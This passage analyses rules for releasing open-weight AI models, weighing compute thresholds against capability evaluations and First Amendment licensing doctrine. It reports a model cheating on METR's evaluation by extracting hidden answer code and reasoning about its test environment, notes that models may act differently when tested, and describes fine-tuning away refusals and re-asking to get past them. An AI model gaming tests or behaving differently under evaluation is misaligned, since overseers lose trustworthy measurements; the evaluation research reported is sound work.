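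*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), the best-known critique of these thresholds, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a hard-coded number to work. Sara Hooker wrote it while running the research arm of Cohere, a company that builds language models.

Much of her evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

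This evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares the models' parameters rather than their training compute. Their developers report that Llama-3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion. The usual formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 operations for Llama-3 8B and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon 180B. Llama-3 8B had less than a twentieth of the parameters but took about a fifth of the compute. It is still the better model, so the comparison supports Hooker's point, but less strongly.

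She also observes that a threshold treats two models alike if they took the same compute, even if only one has had safety training. This is a serious objection to a rule about hosted models, but it matters less for open-weight release, since anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the safety training away.

Her strongest argument is that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that no government that adopted 10^25 or 10^26 explained why it chose that number. Heim and Koessler accept the uncertainty but draw the opposite conclusion. They want to cover models larger than any that people have examined because nobody knows what those models can do.

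On that view, 10^26 was a sensible threshold in July 2024, when no developer had officially reported a model that large. But Heim and Koessler report that the compute behind notable models had been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, the largest runs would go from 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^27 in two years. The threshold is meant to mark where unfamiliar models begin, but by then models well above it would be familiar.

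### How a fixed threshold decays

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C₀ / r^t

where C₀ is the amount needed at the start. The table applies this to a capability that at first takes 10^26 operations.

| Yearly fall | After one year | After two years | After three years |
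|---|---|---|---|
| twofold | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| tenfold | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| twentyfold | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

Suppose lawmakers set the threshold at 10^26 operations because models trained with that much compute had begun to give useful help with pathogens. Model B's developer used 4.8 × 10^24. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, that amount would be enough to reach the same capability after about two years and nine months, even without specialised data. If it fell sixfold each year, this would take about twenty months. At the chip speed and $2 an hour assumed earlier for Model A, training a model with this capability would cost $139 million at first. Three years later it would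 cost about $5 million at the slower rate and $640,000 at the faster one.

A lot depends on r, which nobody knows well. For years the standard figure was threefold, which Anson Ho and an earlier group of colleagues estimated in 2024 from models released between 2012 and 2023. That estimate covered only pre-training, the main training run, and left out gains from later refinements.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a broader measure. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place the models and benchmarks on one scale, so that the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty predicts the score. They then estimated how much capability developers were getting from their compute at different dates. Their estimates were higher than earlier ones but, in their words, "broadly consistent with prior work."

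*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published later the same month, gave a much higher estimate. It comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours strict limits on AI development. For each of several scores on a general index of AI performance, it takes the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to show how quickly the minimum fell. The weighted average across the scores is a nearly sixtyfold fall per year, and the median is sixteenfold. After considering other evidence, the author settled on about twentyfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and two hundredfold.

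That range is very wide, and the individual results vary even more. The compute needed fell about twofold a year at one score and about thirty thousandfold at another. The method is also biased because it always selects the model that used the least compute, so a model whose compute was underestimated is likely to set the trend. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic argued that newer models do better partly because developers tune them to the benchmarks, and that test questions leak into training data over time. The critic still agreed that threefold was too low.

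Ho and colleagues had tried nearly the same calculation in an appendix. Their estimates ranged from twofold to four hundredfold, with a median of about tenfold, and they considered the method quite unreliable. The MIRI author replies that Ho's preferred method has its own problem, since a crucial step depends on just 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama. Both complaints seem fair. Together they support roughly the position in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that the compute needed falls severalfold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could shift some estimates by close to a factor of ten. Epoch is a research group that tracks AI training runs, and several of Ho's co-authors work there.

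The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Ho and colleagues left distilled models, which learn from the outputs of other models, out of their main estimate to isolate what a developer's own compute achieves. The MIRI analysis includes them because it estimates how soon others can cheaply match an existing capability. MIRI's approach is better for a release rule, because someone who wants help with a pathogen can download and use a capable model whether or not it learned from a larger one.

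All of these estimates use general benchmarks, so the rate for a specific dangerous skill could be quite different. But even if efficiency only doubles each year, the bottom of MIRI's range, reaching a given capability takes an eighth as much compute after three years. Legislators can therefore expect a compute threshold written into a statute to go out of date before most statutes do, without knowing r precisely.

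### Published models that fall below the line

Open-weight developers mostly follow the leading closed models, so they benefit most from being able to match earlier models with less compute. A developer that matches a closed model a year later needs a third of the original compute if training efficiency improves threefold a year, and a twentieth if it improves twentyfold. The threshold would cover the closed model, whose weights were not going to be published anyway, and could easily miss the open one.

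In September 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model that Epoch estimates took 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train, about one twenty-sixth of the 10^26 threshold. It scored 65.9 on the index MIRI used, while GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 21.5. Heim and Koessler list GPT-4 among the models that probably took more than 10^25 operations. A threshold of 10^25 would therefore probably have covered GPT-4 but missed DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the much stronger model.

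Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, in its reasoning mode, performed better than the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier. Training the newer model took roughly 7.8 × 10^23 operations, around a tenth of the compute used for the older one.

Developers have since released stronger open models, and some may have used far more compute than DeepSeek did. Suppose a developer started from 3.8 × 10^24 in September 2025 and quadrupled its compute every year. It would reach about 1.5 × 10^25 in September 2026 and wouldn't cross 10^26 until early 2028. On that path, a 10^26 release ban passed today wouldn't affect the developer for more than a year, however capable its models became.

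### Capability that the count leaves out

Efficiency gains weaken the link between training compute and capability slowly enough for a regulator to watch, but other techniques weaken it much more abruptly. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) group these techniques as fine-tuning, reusing existing models, expanding a trained model into a larger one, and using extra computation when the model is run.

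Distillation is the main form of reuse. A small "student" model can acquire much of the skill of a large "teacher" model, but its compute total may count only its own training run. A legislature could add the teacher's compute to the student's, but the developer may have used a rival's hosted model and not know how much compute it took to train. For rules that require paperwork, Arnold and Bernardo would let one filing cover a model and its near copies. For rules meant to prevent a specific danger, which plainly include weight release rules, Arnold and Bernardo think coverage may have to extend to distilled models, because otherwise the rule stops working.

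Fine-tuning takes even less compute, typically under 1% of the main training run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Someone could take a published model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations and train it further on biology with another 4 × 10^22, which would raise the total by only 1%. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements after the main run can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They nevertheless recommended counting only the main run, partly because the later work used so little compute. That advice no longer suits at least some models. The MIRI analysis notes that xAI's Grok 4 used a lot of compute after the main run, which a statute that counted only the main run would miss.

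The executive order's separate threshold of 10^23 for biological sequence models risked both false alarms and misses. Hooker points out that the protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it about sixfold without clearly being more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid this lower threshold by keeping biological sequences to less than half of the training data. Galactica-120B, a science model, could process such sequences but probably did not count as a biological model for this reason. Heim and Koessler were unsure that compute thresholds suit biology at all, because specialised biological tools depend much more on data quality and need about a hundredth of the compute of general models.

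Thresholds based on training compute also miss the computation used at inference, when a model runs after training. A model can use more computation per question by writing out long chains of reasoning before it answers, or by producing many answers and choosing the best. Epoch has estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap about as large as a typical year of progress at the frontier. A threshold set between the two models' training compute would have covered only GPT-4.5, the weaker model.

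Arnold and Bernardo reasonably argue that training-compute thresholds are still meaningful, because when two models get the same amount of compute at the time of use, the one with more training compute still tends to do better. Open-weight release weakens this argument. A company that hosts a model can limit how long it reasons for each customer, but someone who has downloaded the weights can let it run for as long as they can pay for the electricity and chips. That may not cost much. The MIRI analysis cites a study in which language models developed working cyber exploits for about $24 each, though harder tasks could cost far more.

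Thresholds may also encourage developers to use these techniques. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that a threshold gives companies another reason to find ways to use less compute, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) warns that developers may game the threshold instead of reducing risk. This effect is probably modest, since companies that spend $100 million on a training run already want to save money. It would be strongest for a developer that is just above the threshold and badly wants to publish.

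### Why no single number sorts Model A from Model B

Lowering a compute threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. No threshold can classify both Model A and Model B correctly, because any threshold low enough to cover B also covers A. Covering B would mean lowering the threshold to 4.8 × 10^24, which would also cover Qwen2.5-72B, a general model from 2024 that is weak by current standards.

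The NTIA's 2024 study of open weights describes how people use small open image models to make sexual images of children, and of adults who never consented. These models fall far below the compute thresholds in any of the American laws, and they lack the tens of billions of parameters that the executive order's definition required. A legislature that lowered its threshold far enough to include them would also cover a huge number of harmless models. A compute threshold is therefore close to useless for restricting the release of these models, and laws against making and sharing the images fit this harm much better.

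False alarms are harder to document because it is difficult to prove that a large model is safe. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* raises this concern about large models for climate research, materials science and public health. The state laws cover only general-purpose models, so they would probably exclude most of these. Hooker's example of multilingual models is more troubling. Each additional language takes more compute, so a developer that wants to serve speakers of a hundred languages may exceed the threshold with a model no more dangerous than an English-only model below it.

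Even Model A is a false alarm only if biology is the sole concern and nobody restores what its developer filtered out. This is why Heim and Koessler treat crossing the threshold as a reason to examine the model more closely. A false alarm that leads to a few weeks of tests does limited damage, and the tests can reveal the mistake, which might never be discovered under a ban.

### Whether regular updating cures the decay

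Nearly everyone in this debate, including those who defend compute thresholds, wants regulators to revise the threshold. Heim and Koessler suggest checking at least every couple of months whether it needs to change. Arnold and Bernardo propose scheduled reviews by a competent agency, with a purpose clause that limits how far the agency can extend the law.

Whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold over time is unclear. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a smaller run now yields the same capability. But lowering it brings in start-ups and universities, and exempting them was one of the main attractions of using compute. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold at the threefold rate for three years to keep covering a pathogen capability would mean regulating training runs that cost $5 million. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this dilemma and add that the threshold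 need not fall as fast as efficiency improves if society gets better at defending itself, and that regulators should raise it if models above it turn out to be harmless.

An agency that decides to lower the threshold over time still has to choose how fast. If it assumes threefold a year and the true rate is sixfold, its threshold will be eight times too high after three years. If the true rate is MIRI's twentyfold, it will be about 300 times too high. The agency could avoid relying on a forecast by testing models and setting the threshold at the compute level where dangerous ones appear, but the rule would then depend mainly on capability tests.

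Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts automatically, following a percentile of the models released each year. She would also replace compute alone with an index of several measures. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that stays a fixed distance below the largest training run. These designs keep the number of covered models manageable, which may be all that a reporting law needs. But a release rule aimed at a particular danger needs a threshold that falls as the dangerous capability takes less compute, and a threshold tied to the largest run rises as those runs grow. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year while the compute needed for the capability falls to a third, the ratio between them grows twelvefold every year.

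Updating the threshold also comes too late for models that developers have already published. Under a reporting law, an agency that lowers its threshold in March can ask in April for a report on a model it missed in January. But a release rule can't undo the January release, because the model is already on thousands of computers. Revising the threshold more often wouldn't help with Model B either, since it fell below the threshold because of the data its developer trained it on, not because the threshold was out of date.

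## What capability evaluations catch and miss

A capability trigger can identify Model B where a compute threshold cannot, but only if evaluators find the danger, which is harder than counting arithmetic operations. With open weights, evaluators also have to predict what people will do to the model after downloading it.

### From a threat scenario to a finding

Evaluators start with a threat scenario, which describes who might cause what harm and how the model would help. For Model B, the scenario might be a person with no scientific training who wants to make a known pathogen. Nobody can run that scenario as an experiment, so the evaluators choose a substitute test. They then try to elicit the model's best performance and compare the score with a cut-off. Finally, somebody has to judge whether the result means the model has the capability named in the rule.

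*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI went through these steps before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. The scenario came from OpenAI's safety policy, under which a model reaches "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

One of OpenAI's stand-in tests used protocols that PhD biologists had carried out themselves and that were not available online. The biologists introduced an error into each protocol and described what would go wrong, and the model had to explain why. Twelve other experts answered questions on the same 52 protocols, and OpenAI set the cut-off at the 80th percentile of their scores. A company committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judged that gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, had not reached High capability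 in biology or cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

### Testing the model that users could make

Evaluators can test a hosted model as customers will get it, with its refusals and filters in place, but that isn't enough for open weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises that a worst-case assessment must cover what the model can do after malicious fine-tuning.

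If a law requires testing a model only as released, the tests can miss what the model can do after further training. In the gpt-oss study, the released model scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues then rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and trained it further on biology. Its score rose above the experts' baseline of roughly 20%.

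They modelled an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, who could not have built such a model from scratch. They taught the model to search the web and trained it on biology datasets, including protocols into which another OpenAI model had inserted errors. The trained model scored one point higher than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on one of the four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. It was worse than the experts at debugging protocols.

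In cybersecurity, extra training on 264 hacking challenges improved the model's performance on professional-level challenges only slightly, by less than the margin of error. On simulated networks, every model tested scored 0% unless it received hints.

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is probably the most thorough public test of an open-weight model before release, but a legislature should be careful about copying its cut-off. OpenAI relied heavily on a comparison with o3, which it had already classed as below High capability. If OpenAI was wrong about o3, it could be wrong about gpt-oss for the same reason.

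It also gave weight to the fact that other open models already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. That comparison is sensible for judging one release, but it has a serious flaw as a legal test, as Wallace and colleagues themselves point out. If each developer published a model slightly better than the last, open models could reach a dangerous level without any single release making a noticeable difference. A trigger therefore needs a fixed cut-off as well as a comparison with what people can already download.

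The study may also have underestimated what an attacker could do, because it used a fairly small set of training data and basic tools. Other researchers have got more out of models by giving them better tools. People who download a model can keep improving their tools for years, and the developer cannot take the model back if they succeed.

For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers set lower capability triggers for open models than for hosted ones. The advice is notable because Z.ai, which published the weights of GLM-5.2, produced the framework jointly with Concordia AI, a safety organisation. However, lower triggers will also block the release of some models that would never have helped anyone make a weapon.

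Few developers seem to test this way. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. There is no standard procedure for such testing, and most researchers have studied only fine-tuning, although users can also merge models or edit their weights directly. A statute that required "testing under modification" without defining it would leave evaluators to decide what it means.

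### Whether filtered knowledge stays out

Model A avoids a biological trigger only if nobody can cheaply restore the biological knowledge that its developer filtered out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effects of filtering last. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The filtered models scored much lower on tests of the subject and did just as well on unrelated tests.

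The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in up to 10,000 steps. This largely failed, whereas fine-tuning usually defeats safeguards added after training within a few hundred steps.

The attack took only about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues think getting good data would be harder for an attacker. They used an existing research collection of fairly harmless material, which together with its test questions had cost more than $200,000 to produce. Truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, although nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

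The filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A second defence, which disrupts how a model processes harmful material, prevented this, but no defence worked against fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. Anyone who downloads Model A could exploit this weakness by connecting it to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues reply that such a person could read the search results without the model. That is true, but a novice may need help understanding them.

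It is also unclear how well these results carry over to a model as large as Model A. The models in the study were weak for their size, and the researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions. When OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, the model did no worse at biology than a comparable model without the cut. Halving is much milder than removal, so the two results don't contradict each other, but developers can evidently mean very different things when they say they filtered their data.

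Newer work suggests that developers can do better than filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge while training a one-billion-parameter model. To make it match an unfiltered model, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. The evidence is less encouraging for models trained on biological sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers improved some dangerous capabilities of Evo 2, a genome model, by fine-tuning it on viral genomes that its developers had left out of its training data.

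Evaluators should therefore not clear Model A just because its developer filtered the training data. They need to test it against adversarial attacks and with a search tool. If it passes, regulators can be reasonably confident in exempting it under a capability trigger.

### Written answers and laboratory work

The choice of stand-in test can reverse a finding about biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models, and the others had only the internet. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

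In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work in a real laboratory with either leading models and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted tasks that together model how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

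The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without AI (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Both studies used models from about mid-2025, and several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were in both. A trigger based on written problems might therefore have covered these models, but one that required proof of success in the laboratory would not have.

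The laboratory study should count for more because it is closer to the harm that legislators fear, but it does not show that the models were harmless. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

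Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The models had no safety classifiers to block answers, but the participants were beginners in both biology and AI use, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a photograph to it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often beat the novices using them. Better training or software could help novices get more out of the same model.

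This kind of study is also slow. The laboratory work ended in August 2025 and the results came out in February 2026, by which time developers had released stronger models. No comparable trial of 2026 models appears to be public. A law requiring such a trial before each release would make developers wait at least two months for the laboratory work alone, and results from a trial done after release would come too late to inform the decision to release.

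### Testing weights that are already public

Governments often test open models only after release. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two of them with closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The stronger one, GLM-5.2, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025.

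DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model, sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. A long run on the simulated network cost an estimated $1.19 with this model, compared with about $85 for the closed models.

This is good evidence that open models were catching up, but it would be weaker support for a legal finding. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results may overstate what the models could do to a well-protected company. But UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. It also could not tell whether a model that stalled partway through an attack lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long task.

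The institute presents the gap as time for defenders to prepare, but a release rule would have needed these results before GLM-5.2 came out in June. Test results for Kimi K3, an open model, also came after its release. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers jointly found it better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks, though well behind the leading US models, and that it helped with attacks without refusing.

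### One model, several scores

Even a test that everyone accepts can give very different numbers. In June, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

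METR's estimate depended on how it scored these attempts. The last column of the table shows the result under a hypothetical law that forbids publishing any model with a time horizon above 20 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Above 20 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | no |
| discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | yes |
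| count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks reliably measure | yes |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its usual method makes sense for judging whether a model can do honest software work, but it could be badly misleading for a trigger about hacking, because extracting hidden code from a test system is itself a kind of break-in.

Agreeing on how to score cheating would not decide the case, because METR's usual method gives a plausible range of 5 to 40 hours, which includes the legal limit of 20. Whether the government had to prove that the model was above the limit or the developer had to prove that it was below, the side with the burden of proof would probably lose. A statute with a numerical limit therefore has to say who bears that burden and how much uncertainty is acceptable.

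Scores also depend on the harness, the software that feeds a model its inputs and carries out its actions. In September 2026 ARC Prize, a benchmark organisation, tested GPT-6 Astra on unfamiliar puzzle games and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model's best score was 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI had designed for its models. At the "low" reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0% respectively. The standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write down, while the other kept the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condensed long histories.

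Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. These puzzles have nothing to do with weapons, and both models are closed, but a test of hacking or biology would have the same problem.

ARC Prize publishes both scores because the standard-harness score allows a fair comparison between companies, while the other score measures what a model can do with the support its developer intended. A release rule needs something closer to the second, since people who download a model will choose whatever software works best. But the best software may not exist yet when evaluators run the test.

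Legislators could address some of these problems by writing the test into the law, including the harness, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the treatment of cheating. Developers would then know how their models would be judged, but the test would soon be out of date, and developers could train their models to do badly on it. Legislators could instead describe the capability and let an agency choose the tests, which would give officials considerable discretion. Under either approach, models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment.

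### Models A and B under a capability trigger

Despite these problems, a capability trigger can sort the two models correctly. Evaluators who gave Model B a set of faulty protocols would probably notice that it was unusually good at troubleshooting them. They could also clear Model A if its filtering survived the attacks.

The trigger still works as training becomes cheaper. If a developer matches Model B's skill next year for a tenth of the cost, the same test will detect it, whether the skill came from specialised data, a larger model's outputs or later fine-tuning. Evaluators can also let the model reason for as long as a well-funded user could afford.

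Evaluators need private test questions and a steady supply of new ones. Some participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found questions from two public tests online, and a model may have seen the same questions in training. If the cut-off is the performance of human experts, evaluators can change the questions without changing the level of skill that the law forbids.

The most serious weakness of a capability trigger may be that it covers a model only if someone tests it. Model B's developer used modest compute and might attract no attention. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that the open ecosystem contains thousands of models and that testing them all under fine-tuning would take a lot of compute. A rule can require every developer to test before publishing, but many of them would be students or small companies with plainly harmless models.

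### Who runs the tests and who pays

Developers currently do much of the testing themselves. They know their models best and can fine-tune them before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But a release ban would give them a reason to test less thoroughly, because better elicitation makes it more likely that they will have to keep the weights private. OpenAI faced no such law when it ran its study. It also brought in SecureBio, a non-profit, to run further biology tests. The fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on those tests.

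Outside testers are more independent, but they often rely on the developer for access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve its report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A law that relied on outside testers would need to protect their right to report what they find. For open-weight releases, the law would also need to give them a way to fine-tune the model before its weights are published.

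Government testers have more authority and no product to sell. The UK government says its institute works directly with developers to find and fix weaknesses before systems are widely used. This depends on developers' cooperation, and a foreign developer that posts its weights online may never take part.

The cost of evaluations varies widely. GPT-6 Astra's best result on the puzzle games cost $19,000 to produce. A worst-case study modelled on the one for gpt-oss could require millions of dollars in computing, plus specialists to build the training data. Going by average attendance, the laboratory trial needed roughly 22,600 hours of paid participants' time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up, helped fund the trial. It also had a seat on the advisory board and advised on parts of the design, though Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over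 the trial.

If developers have to pay for testing, the burden will fall hardest on small ones. Training Model B would cost about $6.7 million at the chip price assumed earlier, so even $1 million of testing would add 15%. A large company would hardly notice that sum. The government could pay instead, but it would need a cheap way to decide which of the thousands of open models to test first.

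## Licensing, official discretion and prior restraint

Whoever runs the tests, someone has to decide whether the results mean that Model B, the small biology specialist, is too dangerous to publish. If the developer must wait for an official's approval, the law is a licensing scheme. Courts are more suspicious of requiring a licence to speak than of penalizing something already said. The choice of trigger affects how much procedure the scheme needs and how much discretion the official has.

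### Permission before and punishment after

If Congress made it a crime to publish a model like Model B, the developer could still publish it, and a prosecutor would then have to prove the crime to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt. If Congress required a licence instead, an official could keep the model private without any evidence, by not acting on the application.

The difference matters most for harmless models. A developer that is confident in its model can publish under the criminal law and defend itself later, but under the licence rule it has to wait like everyone else. The official also has more reason to refuse than to approve, because people will blame her if she approves a model that helps a poisoner, but will probably never hear about a useful model she held back. In *Southeastern Promotions v. Conrad* (1975), a case about a city that refused to let the musical *Hair* use its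 theatre, the Supreme Court said that a free society would rather punish the few who abuse free speech than silence everyone in advance.

Open weights weaken the case for this preference for punishment after publication, because punishing the publisher does not retrieve the file. After the government's action against Anthropic in June 2026, the law firm Paul, Weiss warned that measures taken after release may fail, particularly for open-source models. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, part of its 2024 study, had already listed government review and approval before release as an option. But the Supreme Court has not treated irreversibility alone as enough to justify a prior restraint. In 1971 the government failed to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, even though publication could not be undone.

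Mark and Scher distinguish that kind of order, a "classic" prior restraint, from an "administrative" one such as a licensing scheme. They say a classic restraint requires proof of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. That phrase comes from Justice Stewart's separate opinion in the Pentagon Papers case, which only one other justice joined, but it shows roughly how strict the standard is. A licensing scheme can be upheld on less proof if it has the right procedures, and Mark and Scher classify a licence for releasing weights as administrative.

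### Films, newspaper racks and rallies

Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film called *Revenge at Daybreak* without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state agreed that the board would have approved the film but prosecuted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction. It did not forbid film licensing altogether, but it set three conditions:

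1. The censor must go to court to stop a film, and must prove there that the First Amendment does not protect it.
2. Before the court rules, the censor may hold up the film only for a short, fixed period.
3. The court must decide promptly.

Maryland had left it to the exhibitor to sue and set no deadline for the board or the courts. In one reported case, the first ruling took four months. Justice Brennan wrote that because "the censor's business is to censor," a board may care less about free expression than a court would.

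*City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988) concerned a law that let the mayor of Lakewood, Ohio, decide who could put newspaper racks on public property. He had to give a reason for refusing, but the law did not list acceptable reasons, so he could write that a rack was not in the public interest. He could also attach any terms he thought necessary and reasonable to a permit. The Court ruled 4–3 for the newspaper, even though it had never applied for a permit. A publisher that needs the mayor's approval every year may soften its coverage of him, and without standards a court cannot easily tell why he refused.

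The newspaper could challenge the whole scheme at once because the permits were closely connected to expression. The Court said that an ordinary building permit law would not normally be open to such a challenge. That limit could be an obstacle for an AI developer if a court accepts that weights are partly speech but regards most releases as functional.

In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the plaintiffs wanted to hold rallies for legalising marijuana. Chicago required a permit for park events with more than fifty people, whatever the event was about. The park district could refuse on 13 listed grounds, such as an incomplete application or a clash with another event. It had to decide within 14 days, extendable to 28, and explain any refusal in writing. The plaintiffs argued that the district should have to go to court itself, as in *Freedman*. A unanimous Supreme Court disagreed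 because the scheme was content-neutral. Such a scheme still needs standards clear enough to guide the official and to let a court review the decision. Mark and Scher write that procedural safeguards are unnecessary for content-neutral schemes, which overstates what *Thomas* allows.

### How the trigger sets the amount of procedure

A licensing scheme based on a count of arithmetic operations has a good chance of facing only the lighter requirements in *Thomas*, while one based on a model's ability to help with pathogens is more likely to need the full *Freedman* procedure.

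| If a court decides that | the First Amendment requires |
|---|---|
| publishing weights is not speech | no special procedure |
| the licence is content-neutral | clear standards and a decision that a court can review |
| the licence is content-based | clear standards, a short fixed delay, a government that goes to court and carries the burden of proof, and a prompt ruling |

Good procedure does not excuse a content-based licence from strict scrutiny. The government would have to provide the procedure and also justify the restriction.

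A compute threshold has less of an advantage than it appears to have in the table, because it determines only who must apply. Suppose a law requires a licence for every model above 10^26 operations and tells an agency to refuse if the model "presents an unacceptable risk". Model A's developer would have to apply because of the compute used, but the agency would judge what the model can do and perhaps what it can explain. A court would probably examine the ground for refusal, and could then require the *Freedman* procedure even though the threshold is neutral. In Chicago, by contrast, neither the fifty-person threshold nor the grounds for refusal depended on anyone's message.

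Under *Thomas*, the grounds for refusing a compute-based licence would also have to be neutral. An agency might refuse because the developer had not finished its tests, completed the form or paid the fee. The filing conditions in New York and Illinois come close to this. Such a scheme can make developers test their models, but it cannot block a model that fails them.

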